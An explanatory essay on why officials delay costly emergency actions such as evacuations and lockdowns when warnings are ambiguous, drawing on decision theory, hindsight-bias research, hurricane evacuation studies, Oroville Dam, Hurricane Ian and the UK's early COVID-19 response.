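# Why decision-makers delay costly emergency action when warnings are ambiguous

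## What counts as delay and how it is judged

An emergency action is a costly protective order, such as an evacuation, a lockdown, the grounding of an aircraft fleet or the shutdown of a plant, that someone gives before the harm is certain. The disruption starts at once and is nearly certain, as families leave home, shops close and hospitals move patients. The harm that the order is meant to prevent is larger but may never come. The decision-maker usually has only an ambiguous warning, which is a signal that fits both a real threat and a harmless explanation, and nobody can state the probability of the threat with confidence. For example, if a pressure gauge inside a dam jumps overnight, it could mean that water is working its way through the embankment or that the gauge is broken.

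Decision-makers often wait when warnings of an emergency are ambiguous. Waiting is sometimes sensible, but it sometimes leads to deaths, and even years later it can be hard to tell whether a particular delay was a mistake.

### The four outcomes

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether officials act and whether the threat materialises. A justified action is one taken in time against a real threat, and a false alarm is action against a threat that never materialises. A miss is a failure to act, or to act in time, against a real threat, and justified inaction is leaving alone a threat that never materialises. The word "justified" is a little misleading because the labels describe how things ended, not whether the decision was good, and a reckless official can get lucky.

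In February 2017, engineers feared that fast erosion would bring down the emergency spillway at Oroville Dam in California and send a wave up to 30 feet high downstream. Three counties ordered people out of communities with about 177,000 residents. The spillway held, so the evacuation was a false alarm by the definition above. Yet *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018), a reconstruction for the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes a county sheriff who had good reason to think he had about an hour. The label is also open to some doubt, because the dam's operators released much more water through the damaged main spillway to lower the lake, which may be why the flood never came.

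### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision-maker can put a number on the chances, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where no such number is available. A war involves uncertainty, and so does a strange reading from a dam with no recorded history of such readings.

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg thought many people would refuse to guess an unknown probability and act as if it were known. He gave a simple example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and a second holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people he asked preferred the second urn when betting on red, and also when betting on black.

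No probability fits both choices. If *p* is the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn, preferring the second urn for red implies that *p* is below one half, while preferring it for black implies that 1 − *p* is below one half, so *p* must be above one half. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but he pointed to a near-identical experiment by John Chipman that had similar results. Some sophisticated people kept to their choices even after Ellsberg showed them the contradiction.

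Ellsberg used the term ambiguity for a quality that depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of information. Reliability and unanimity matter a good deal in emergencies. A control room can have plenty of data and still face high ambiguity because its instruments or experts disagree, and more data of the same doubtful kind may not help much.

In dam safety, *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) sorts physical signs into four levels of threat. A new patch of seepage near the dam is at the lowest level, where staff investigate. If the seepage runs cloudy or speeds up, the threat is at the second level. The dam may or may not be about to breach, and the guide advises people to prepare to leave. Evacuation is among the options only from the third level, which includes signs such as a rapidly growing sinkhole.

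If an emergency manager knew that the chance of a breach was 30%, they could compare it with the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting leads to smaller losses, on average, than not acting. But if honest estimates range from 1% to 40% and the threshold lies somewhere in between, two careful people can look at the same seepage and disagree about whether to act.

### Where the hours go

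Not all the time between a warning and a response is blameworthy delay, because some of it is used to gather information. How much the rest matters depends on the decision window, the time between the first usable warning and the point when action can no longer prevent most of the harm. Losing six hours may do little harm if the window is three days, but may lead to the loss of a town if the window is seven hours.

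It helps to divide the time into five stages. In the invented case below, a pressure gauge in an old dam jumps at 2 a.m. The gauge has given false readings before. If everyone worked promptly, people in the town downstream would start leaving at 4 a.m., but in every version of the case they start at 10 a.m.

| Stage | What has to happen | How six hours disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the signal | The reading goes into a log that nobody opens until the day shift |
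| Interpretation | Someone works out what it may mean | The night engineer sees it, remembers the last faulty reading and waits for a technician to check the gauge by hand |
| Decision | Someone judges whether to act | The engineer and the emergency manager agree that the dam may be failing, and go on discussing whether to wake the town |
| Authorisation | Someone with the legal power gives the order | The emergency manager wants to evacuate, but only the county executive can sign, and she is on a flight |
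| Execution | The order reaches people and takes effect | The executive signs at once, then staff find the telephone alert system down and go door to door |

These five nights would look identical in a report that gave only the two clock times, though they have little in common. A better alarm would help on the first night but not on the fourth. The hand check is hard to judge because everybody would have called the engineer prudent if the gauge had turned out to be broken.

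Records seldom allow this kind of breakdown. Sorensen and Mileti remark that researchers have rarely measured the delay before officials issue a warning, and that often nobody records it. For Oroville, they went back to the three county sheriffs and made best estimates of the time each took to decide and the time each then took to get a message out. In Butte County, next to the dam, the sheriff decided 20 minutes after learning of the danger, and the first public message went out 31 minutes later. Yuba County took 45 minutes to decide and another 48 to get its message out, partly because its alert system failed. Sutter County took 50 minutes to decide and only 13 to get its message out. Yuba and Sutter therefore took nearly the same time to decide but differed by 35 minutes in getting the message out. Sorensen and Mileti acknowledge that three counties are too few to isolate causes, but they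 judge that having no pre-written message delayed Butte County's warning by 15 to 20 minutes.

The choice of starting time affects the measured delay more than any of this. Butte County's total of 51 minutes runs from 3:30 p.m., when the sheriff learned that the spillway might fail, to 4:21, when the first public message went out. But geologists at the dam had begun to worry at about 2:00, which would make the delay about 2 hours and 20 minutes. They estimated that the erosion would reach the base of the spillway in two hours, so the message went out after they had expected that to happen. Meanwhile, people at the top of the dam discussed when the situation would count as an emergency and who had the power to declare one. The sheriff was at the command post partly by luck, because he had decided to take the rest of the day off and stopped there on his way home to thank the staff.

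The 2015 guide has a checklist for emergency managers that touches on most of the same stages: whether procedures exist for verifying a threat, who takes over when the designated person is unavailable, and whether the people responsible for warnings have the legal authority to issue them. The guide also notes that decisions are slower at night. Its advice is drawn from earlier research, and it gives no figures for how many minutes each item adds or saves.

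### Judging the decision afterwards

Anyone who reviews a delay already knows what happened, and that knowledge is hard to put aside. Fischhoff tested this with students in Israel in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). The students read descriptions of about 150 words of events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group was not told which outcome had occurred. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. All five groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the description.

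Fischhoff ran six versions of the study, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than people who knew no outcome. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. In one group, students who knew no outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while comparable students who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which makes it a particular problem for reviews of rare disasters.

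The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. One detail in the war story was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. This finding bears most directly on warnings, because a reviewer has to decide which of many signals an official should have noticed. In *Hindsight bias*, a later note on his own work, Fischhoff traces the idea partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which examined how people blamed the naval commander there for missing signals buried in noise.

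Asking people to set aside what they knew did little to reduce the rise. In a second experiment, students had to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, they had to guess what other students who did not know the outcome had answered, which is roughly what an inquiry has to do. The rise was 8.7 points.

The size and generality of hindsight bias are less settled than its fame suggests. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment from Fischhoff's 1975 study with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Two other attempts to replicate the study, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Both added measures of depressive symptoms, and they may share a sample. After failing to find support for a related prediction, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues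 (2026) concluded that researchers in their field had overestimated how general the bias is. Rubin quotes this conclusion in an essay on preregistration.

American negligence law requires courts to judge a defendant by what the defendant knew before the injury. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested this kind of judgment more directly than the original study and found a similar effect. In it, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to half an hour of testimony about whether a city should pay a drawbridge operator through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood costing $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Of the students who heard the case as a planning hearing, 24% would have hired the operator. Of those who heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, 57% held that the city should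 have hired one. A judge's instruction to think of other ways events could have gone made no measurable difference.

Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole 33-point gap, because the samples were small and a trial may invite blame in a way that a hearing does not. The case also concerned a standing precaution, which could be considered calmly for hours. Still, the result shows that a choice most people would make beforehand can look negligent to most people afterwards. Omission bias may soften some of these verdicts, since people tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, or to judge it less harshly.

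People judging a delay should not ignore outcomes altogether. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have failed to treat outcomes systematically as possible evidence about the earlier probability or the quality of a decision. Fischhoff also allowed outcomes some role, since someone who has seen several near-identical conflicts can properly learn from the next one. If an engineer put the chance of a breach at one in ten thousand and the dam broke the next morning, the estimate should be re-examined. But the breach is evidence about the dam, and whether the engineer could have known better at 3 a.m. depends on what the files and instruments showed then.

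### The warnings nobody investigates

Reviewers also see mostly the cases that ended badly. Suppose gauges across many dams jump a total of 100 times in a decade, staff wait each time, and two of the jumps precede a breach. Investigators will examine the two breaches and find that staff ignored a warning both times. They won't examine the other 98 cases, in which staff saw the same kind of reading and were right to wait. Someone who read only the inquiries would think a jumping gauge was a sure sign of disaster, when it preceded one in 2% of cases.

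False alarms are counted for American tornado warnings but not for most other kinds of emergency. According to *False alarms and close calls*, 76% of the tornado warnings in 2003 had no matching tornado. Researchers studied Oroville partly because the flood did not happen, which left residents at home and easy to survey. But officials there had acted, and there is much less to study when officials rightly ignore a warning.

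A fair judgement of delay therefore depends on what the decision-maker could have known at the time and what it would have cost to act on every warning as strong as this one. In the invented example, one jump in 50 came before a breach. If evacuating the town costs $2 million and an unwarned breach would cost $300 million, evacuating every time means spending $100 million for each breach caught, which is worthwhile. If only one jump in 500 came before a breach, the figure would be $1 billion. That is more than an unwarned breach would cost, so the engineer's decision to wait for the technician looks right even in the year the dam broke.

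False alarms may also reduce trust in warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports that expected deaths are 12% to 29% higher when the share of false alarms is one standard deviation higher. But Mileti and Sorensen call the "cry wolf" effect a myth, especially where officials explain why the alarm was false, and *False alarms and close calls* also questions it. Of the three, only the tornado study measures casualties, so it seems unwise to assume that repeated false alarms do no harm.

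The Oroville evacuation was a good decision when judged by these two questions. At 3:50 p.m. the sheriff knew that the erosion was about 30 feet from the spillway and advancing at about 30 feet an hour, and warnings that strong about a major dam are rare enough that a county could reasonably evacuate for every one of them. The hour and a half before he heard about the erosion is harder to defend. Calling him at 2:00 would have been almost no trouble, even if staff had called about every worrying patch of erosion that winter.

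## When waiting is the right choice

In the invented dam case, evacuating the town after every jump of the gauge is worthwhile if more than one jump in 150 is followed by a breach. That threshold is the $2 million cost of an evacuation divided by the $300 million cost of an unwarned breach. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss problem and use it to work out what a forecast is worth to someone who has to pay for precautions.

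### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent. An official who acts on every warning pays C every time. One who never acts loses L whenever the threat is real, an average of pL per warning, where p is the probability that the threat is real. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, compares these two averages to find the cheaper policy for someone who knows only how often the bad weather comes. Acting is cheaper if pL is greater than C, which means that p is greater than the action threshold, C/L.

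L includes only the losses that the action would prevent. If a flood will ruin the houses whether or not people leave, the houses don't count. This makes L hard to state in money, while C is often known fairly well. Taylor (2007), in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, puts the cost of fully evacuating the Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina at about $30 million to $50 million. A commander who would evacuate at a 5% chance of disaster in effect values the avoidable loss at $600 million to $1 billion. Most of that must be deaths and injuries, since moving people does not save buildings.

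Florida International University's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026) describes a model by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson that counts evacuation costs, injuries (at an average of $133,066 each), and the lasting effects of bad forecasts. They estimate that a skilled forecast saves about $200,000 per storm at small military bases and more than $70 million at large ones, compared with a forecast that has no skill.

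The threshold also depends on how many people obey. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) separates the cost of giving an order, such as police and emergency crews, from the cost of people leaving. Suppose the order costs 2, a full evacuation costs another 8, and full evacuation would prevent a loss of 100 if disaster struck. If everyone obeys, the threshold is 10%. If half stay at home, the total cost is 6 and the loss prevented is only 50, so the threshold is 12%. If four in five stay, it is 18%. If past false alarms have made people less likely to obey, an official therefore needs stronger evidence before ordering another evacuation. The model is theoretical, and researchers still disagree about how much false alarms reduce obedience in practice.

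Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* treats the fable as the same problem. Villagers who run up the hill lose working time but save the flock if there is a wolf. They should keep responding to the boy's cries as long as the chance of a wolf is above C/L, even after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that perhaps the boy's mistake was to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

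### Adding the option to wait

The simple rule offers two choices, to act or not to act, and omits what officials do most often, which is wait. An emergency manager who holds off at noon can decide again at 6 p.m. with a newer forecast. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr therefore replaced "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait".

Suppose that acting costs 10, the avoidable loss is 100 and the probability of harm is 15%. The threshold is 10%, so under the simple rule the official should act. But suppose also that waiting a few hours would show whether the threat is real. An official who waits spends nothing if the threat is false, but if it is real, still pays 10 to act and is too late to prevent all of the harm.

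| Choice | Cost if the threat is real (15%) | Cost if it is false (85%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Wait, when late action averts 60% of the loss | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Wait, when late action averts 20% of the loss | 10 + 80 = 90 | 0 | 13.5 |

Waiting is the best choice if late action still averts 60% of the loss, but acting now is best if late action averts only 20%. The two choices are equally good if late action averts about 43%.

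The value of waiting is the expected saving from deciding later with better information, minus the expected protection lost by waiting. Here the official has an 85% chance of saving the 10 that a false alarm would cost, which is worth 8.5, and a 15% chance of losing the protection that only early action could give. The expected loss of protection is 6 if late action averts 60% of the loss, which makes the value of waiting 2.5, but it rises to 12 if late action averts 20%, which makes the value of waiting minus 3.5.

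The option to wait raises the threshold for acting at once. If late action can still avert 60% of the harm, the official should act immediately only if the probability is above 20%, twice the threshold from the simple C/L rule. An official who waits at 15% may therefore be behaving sensibly, even though the probability exceeds C/L. But this depends on how much of the harm late action can still avert, and in an epidemic, where harm can grow exponentially, that share can shrink within days.

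The example favors waiting because it assumes that the later reading is always right. Suppose it is right only 80% of the time. An official who waits will then sometimes act late on a false threat, and will fail to act on one real threat in five. The average cost of waiting rises from 7.5 to 10.7, which is worse than acting now. If the reading is right 90% of the time, the average cost is 9.1, which is slightly better than acting now. If no new information is coming, waiting has no benefit and reduces protection. The night engineer at the dam can therefore justify waiting for a technician whose check will nearly settle the matter, but a long telephone call with a colleague who knows no more than the engineer is much harder to justify.

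Decision-makers facing a real warning can choose to wait many times. Regnier and Harr model a choice every six hours, as new forecasts arrive, and work backwards from the end. At the last moment when preparing would still help, the simple rule of comparing pL with C applies. Six hours earlier, the decision-maker compares the cost of preparing now with the average cost of waiting until the last decision. They repeat this comparison for each earlier decision, back to the present. Preparing late also costs more in their model, as boarding up a building in a hurry does. The resulting rule is to subtract the value of waiting from pL before comparing it with C. In a fuller paper, *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall*, they note that the usual cost-loss calculation neglects this value.

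Kim and Bickel (2008), in *Roads or Radar*, built a similar model in which the decision-maker can, at each stage, ignore the storm for good, act, or wait and perhaps pay for monitoring. They assume that today's estimate of the probability equals the average of what tomorrow's estimate might be, which is also a useful rule in practice. If a county's staff privately expect tomorrow's forecast to look worse, they should raise their estimate today, because otherwise they are waiting for information they already have. Kim and Bickel also note that the estimate hardly changes between updates while a storm is far away, and only moves towards zero or one when landfall is close.

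### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists reached much the same idea by thinking about forests. This work began in 1974 with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's paper used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public woodland. The city could delay the road and still build it the next year, but it could not get the old trees back after cutting them down.

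*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument with two periods. Suppose a plot of land will be worth 10 next year if the owner builds on it. If it stays as forest, it will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and the owner will know which by next year. An owner who waits can build if the forest turns out to be worth 0 and keep it if it turns out to be worth 16, which averages 13. The option value is the difference between 13 and 10, so the owner should build this year only if an extra year of development brings in more than 3. An analyst who compares only the averages, 10 for building and 8 for forest, would miss the option value and see no reason to keep the forest.

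In symbols, if B is next year's benefit and E stands for an average over what might happen, the option value is

E[max(B if built, B if preserved)] − max(E[B if built], E[B if preserved]).

This value can never be negative, because choosing after learning the facts is, on average, at least as good as choosing beforehand. It does not depend on the owner disliking risk. Fisher stresses that it requires both learning and flexibility. If the owner learns nothing by next year, postponing the choice gains nothing, and if the owner has already built, the information is useless. He also admits that he was one of the many analysts who used averages and left this value out.

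Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity. This is not a general argument for either caution or delay, because waiting protects the forest in their example but leaves people in the path of the water in a flood emergency.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on a policy can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for more information. But environmental damage may also be permanent, which is a reason to act before that information arrives. Which reason is stronger depends on how uncertain the policy's costs and the environmental damage are, and how quickly that uncertainty will shrink.

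The effect can be large. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a pollutant whose future damage is uncertain and a policy whose cost is unrecoverable. Without uncertainty, society should adopt the policy once the damage it prevents is worth its cost, but uncertainty multiplies that threshold. If damage has no trend but typically varies by 20% a year, and the discount rate is 4%, the threshold doubles. Pindyck also reports Charles Kolstad's finding that faster learning is a reason to pollute less now if the policy's costs are recoverable, but could be a reason to pollute either less or more if some of them are not.

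Unlike climate policy, an evacuation has a fixed deadline. Before that deadline, an official who waits can still order an evacuation, but one who has already emptied a city cannot undo the lost day. After the deadline, inaction is as irreversible as any order. The option value of waiting can therefore fall from considerable to zero within a day.

Some emergency actions are also much easier to undo than others. A regulator can lift the grounding of an aircraft fleet as soon as engineers have checked the planes, so grounding the fleet keeps most of the flexibility of waiting. Pindyck notes that governments can often begin with policies of limited scope. In an emergency, officials can likewise start by opening shelters or moving hospital patients, which costs far less than a full evacuation and makes a later one faster.

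### When the probability is only a range

All of these calculations use a single value for p, the probability of disaster. At the dam, honest estimates of the chance of a breach ran from 1% to 40%. If the cost of acting is still 10 and the avoidable loss is still 100, the threshold for acting is 10%, which falls inside that range.

One approach is to average the models' estimates. Suppose one group of engineers has a model that gives 1% and another has a model that gives 40%. If the official thinks the two models are equally likely to be right, the average is 20.5%, and acting is better than doing nothing. If the official gives the pessimistic model a weight of only 20%, the average is 8.8%, and acting is not worthwhile. Acting becomes worthwhile when that weight passes 23%, but the official may have no good basis for choosing a weight of 20% over 25%.

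The main alternative is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. Acting now costs 10 whichever model is right. Never acting costs up to 40 on average if the pessimists are right, so the cautious choice is to act. If the official can wait to learn which model is right, and late action averts 60% of the loss, waiting costs up to 20 and acting now is still the cautious choice. But if late action averts 90% of the loss, waiting costs at most 8, so the cautious choice is to wait.

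Caution can also be a reason not to act. The examples so far treat the loss from acting as known, but an evacuation may trap people on the road as the storm arrives. Noah Dormady, who studies evacuation decisions at Ohio State University, says that in some major disasters badly run evacuations have killed more people than the event itself. If the loss from evacuating could be anywhere from 10 to 60, its worst case exceeds the 40 for staying put, and an official who guards against the worst case will leave people where they are.

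Dislike of ambiguity, a common explanation for delay, can account for waiting only when acting seems the greater unknown, as it may if nobody has ever evacuated the town before. Ellsberg's subjects preferred to bet on the urn whose contents they knew. In most emergencies, people know what they will lose by acting but not the odds of harm if they do nothing, so someone with the same preference should act sooner.

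A weakness of worst-case reasoning is that the decision depends on who sets the top of the range. An engineer who says "up to 9%" instead of "up to 40%" reverses the decision, and somebody can nearly always imagine a higher figure. Pindyck raises this problem for climate policy. Not knowing where a catastrophic threshold lies is a reason to act earlier, but he asks how much earlier, and whether countries should go as far as cutting emissions to 1930 levels. He offers no formula and says he knows of none. For a dam or a storm, it is probably most practical to work out the answer under both methods. If they agree, the ambiguity doesn't matter to the decision. If they disagree, the official knows which estimate needs checking and can ask whether anyone could check it before it is too late to act.

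### What hurricane forecasts allow

Hurricanes are a good test of the theory because they take days to arrive, forecasters update their predictions every six hours, and a large evacuation takes a day or more. But the forecast becomes precise too late. For 2007, the US National Hurricane Center drew its forecast cone so that the storm's centre had about a two-thirds chance of staying inside. Kim and Bickel list the cone's radius as 39 nautical miles for a forecast 12 hours ahead, 99 for 36 hours and 179 for 72 hours. They add that when a storm is more than about 30 hours away, it is usually hard to tell whether it will strike a given place.

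In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008), Eva Regnier combined a model of how Atlantic storms move, based on the tracks of past hurricanes, with typical evacuation times. In her model, officials who accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes will find that at least 76% of their evacuations are false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%. Two or three days before they arrive, many of the storms that will hit a city appear to have only a modest chance of doing so. To evacuate for nine in ten of them, officials must also evacuate for all the other storms that look equally threatening, and most of those go elsewhere.

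If 76% of evacuations are false alarms, a county pays for about four evacuations for each storm that hits. By the cost-loss rule, these evacuations are worthwhile overall if evacuating before a strike saves more than about four times what an evacuation costs. If 90% are false alarms, the saving has to be ten times the cost. A low-lying, densely populated coast seems to meet this test easily. A well-built town a few miles inland may not, and an official there could reasonably accept more than a 10% chance of a miss. Regnier's figures come from the movements of past storms, and forecasts have improved, so the share of false alarms may be lower today, but officials still have to weigh false alarms against misses.

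In the same model, if large population centres could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, they would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. Regnier (2020) returned to the question in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, using the National Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2014 to 2018. In some regions that need 48 to 72 hours to prepare, each six-hour cut in preparation time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

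A county can gain those hours by moving people faster, even if forecasts don't improve. Kim and Bickel's title refers to the choice between spending on roads and on radar. For the same reason, a place with slow roads should often order people out on weaker evidence than its neighbour, even if both face the same storm and value lives equally.

### When officials give the order

Some local officials act before the last moment. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* (Lehman, Lindell and colleagues, 2020) used post-storm assessments to compare when local governments issued evacuation warnings with when the National Hurricane Center issued its own notices. The times spread over 85 hours, though the vast majority fell within a 40-hour span. Nearly 30% of jurisdictions issued evacuation warnings before the Center had issued a hurricane warning for their area, and only 5% took more than 25 hours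 after it. Coastal counties issued theirs significantly earlier than inland counties, as they should if they have more to lose and more people to move.

About two thirds of jurisdictions acted within 25 hours of the Center's warning. It is difficult to say whether that was late. In 2010 the Center began issuing hurricane warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24, because emergency managers needed longer to evacuate growing coastal populations (Masters, 2010, *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times*). An order issued ten hours after a 36-hour warning leaves 26 hours, which would be plenty for a small county and far too little for a large city. Lehman and colleagues compared the timing of evacuation orders with the Center's notices, not with the time each place needed to evacuate. Their figures therefore rule out the claim that officials are always late, but don't show how many were.

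It is also unclear how far officials reason as the theory recommends. For *Local Emergency Management Agencies' Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making and Population Warning*, Chen Chen, Elissa Yeates and two colleagues surveyed local emergency agencies in hurricane-prone counties in 2024. Of the 44 that replied, 41 said they consider the National Hurricane Center's notices, 37 how long an evacuation would take, and 11 the risk of a false alarm. Only four said they consider what an evacuation would cost households, and the figures for businesses and government were the same.

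If the answers are accurate, C hardly enters most of these decisions, and worry about wasted money cannot be the main reason for waiting. But the answers may be inaccurate, because few officials would want to say in a survey that they weigh lost business income against lives, and about four in five agencies did not reply. When asked about timing, 28 of the 44 said it depended on the situation. Approval seems to add little delay. Half expected their chief executive to approve an order within 30 minutes, and nine in ten expected approval within an hour.

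An experiment gives better evidence about one cause of late orders, difficulty with probabilities. Dormady (2022), in *Informational Determinants of Large-area Hurricane Evacuations*, tested 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials, along with 227 students. The participants first took a test of their skill with probability and statistics, then received a series of forecasts for an approaching storm and had to decide whether, when, and whom to evacuate. The storm was Hurricane Rita, which struck near the Louisiana-Texas border in 2005, but nobody told the participants that.

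The more numerate emergency managers were almost twice as likely as the less numerate ones to give their communities extra time to leave, and the extra time came to 8.8 hours. Participants generally knew they were ordering out more people than necessary, but numeracy cut the excess by more than half. The more numerate managers evacuated earlier but ordered out fewer people, which suggests that they understood the forecasts better, since nervousness alone would have led them to evacuate more people. Less numerate participants were more likely to avoid information given as a probability, such as the forecast cone.

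The nine-hour difference linked to numeracy may partly reflect education or experience, since researchers can't assign numeracy at random. The effect of forecast information is larger and more secure, because Dormady's team assigned that information at random. According to Ohio State's account, participants who received the most complete forecasts gave communities between 16.6 and 22.8 more hours. But the experiment used only one storm, and it struck. If it had turned out to sea, the officials who ordered people out nine hours earlier would have ordered a costly and unnecessary evacuation, and some of those who waited would have appeared to make the right choice.

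### A county that planned to wait

Until 2010, Lee County in south-west Florida planned each evacuation for a hurricane one category stronger than forecast. It then made waiting its official policy, adopting a "Just in Time" approach of evacuating only the areas that the current forecast required. WUSF's *Did Lee County's 'Just-in-Time' evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?* (2022) traces the change to new surge maps, which would have made the old approach much more expensive. There was a case for waiting, since Daniel Noah, a National Weather Service meteorologist, estimated that 20% of the six million people who left home for Hurricane Irma in 2017 had no need to go.

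Hurricane Ian made landfall in Lee County, Florida, on Wednesday 28 September 2022. On the Monday, the National Hurricane Center said that the risk of a life-threatening surge was highest between Fort Myers, in Lee County, and Tampa Bay. Mann (2022), reporting for NPR, found that the official warning that day appeared to require a mandatory evacuation under the county's own plan, and that at least one neighbouring county ordered one. Lee County issued its first order at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 32 hours before landfall. The county manager, Roger Desjarlais, said officials had considered an order on Monday but "given the uncertainty of the path, the timing just wasn't right". By late October, officials had linked 57 deaths in the county to the storm.

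The county blamed its delay on a sudden rise in the surge forecast the day before landfall, and Daniel Trescott, a former regional planner, thought residents had enough time. Reporters looked closely at Lee County because so many people had died there, but the case against the delay doesn't depend on the deaths. Even under the "Just in Time" plan, people in the most exposed areas should have left 48 hours before landfall. A 2020 regional study found that evacuating the most exposed zone would take 36 hours, and the county's website listed up to 41 hours for people moving to safety within the county. Residents had much less than 32 hours, because at 6:30 p.m. on Tuesday the county told them to take shelter by 8 p.m.

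Desjarlais was right that the storm's path was uncertain on Monday. But waiting for it to become clear could not have worked, because forecasters usually struggle to tell whether a storm will strike a given place until about 30 hours before landfall, and the county needed at least 36 hours to move people out.

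## Waiting for evidence while COVID-19 spread

Lee County had a deadline, the last hour at which people could still get out, and waiting did fairly little harm before then. An epidemic has no such deadline, because each infected person infects others. The harm that a late order fails to prevent grows every day, and by a larger amount each day.

### How a week multiplies the harm

While few people are immune and nobody has changed their habits, infections double at roughly regular intervals. If the doubling time is T days, a delay of d days multiplies infections by 2^(d/T). A week's delay doubles them if the doubling time is seven days and quadruples them if it is three and a half.

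Officials also see the epidemic late. People fall ill some days after they catch the virus and reach hospital some days after that, so today's admissions reflect earlier infections. Suppose, for illustration, a ten-day lag between infection and admission. The table gives the growth in infections during a week's delay, during the lag, and during both together.

| Doubling time | One-week delay | Ten-day lag | Both |
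|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 times | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 4 times | 11 times |
| 3.5 days | 4 times | 7.2 times | 29 times |
| 3 days | 5 times | 10 times | 51 times |

Suppose a country's hospitals can admit 1,000 patients a day, and admissions double every three and a half days. Even if a lockdown stopped all growth in infections at once, admissions would keep rising for ten days, to about seven times their level on the day it began. The government therefore has to act while admissions are below about 140 a day, when the wards look quiet. If it waits another week, admissions will be about 550 a day, which still seems manageable, but they will then peak at about 4,000 even with a lockdown.

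The arithmetic overstates the harm from delay if people start avoiding each other without an order. Much of the disagreement over Britain's first lockdown concerns how much people had done so before it began.

### What ministers knew in February

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings experts together to advise the UK government in a crisis, first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, as a precaution, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). The report comes from the public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by retired judge Heather Hallett, and covers the main decisions of the UK's four governments.

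The warning in January was ambiguous because scientists did not know whether the virus was spreading steadily from person to person outside China, or whether people without symptoms could pass it on. Hallett accepted this, but found that the threat should have been clear by the end of the month. By then the virus had reached the UK, and scientists knew that it was making many more people seriously ill in China than the official figures showed. She called February "a lost month" in the executive summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reprinted.

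Advisers had told ministers that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'* reported that Graham Medley, an infectious disease modeller, told the Inquiry that the risk of overwhelming the National Health Service (NHS) first came up in February. Yet neither the Cabinet nor COBR, the government's crisis committee, met during the mid-February school holidays. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair COBR until 2 March. Hallett attributed his slowness to optimism, other priorities and scepticism from earlier disease scares in the UK. That scepticism looks like the "cry wolf" effect in a single official. The Cabinet Office and the health department had also given Johnson misleading assurances that the country's pandemic plans were sound.

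Ministers can hardly be faulted for not closing the country in February, when a lockdown was certain to do enormous harm and the UK had hardly any known cases. The stronger criticism is that they also neglected less drastic steps. Waiting is valuable only if it brings information, and Britain had too little testing to learn much while it waited. Nor did any of the four governments plan for a lockdown, although planning would not have committed them to imposing one. In her statement on publication, *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called this failure to plan remarkable.

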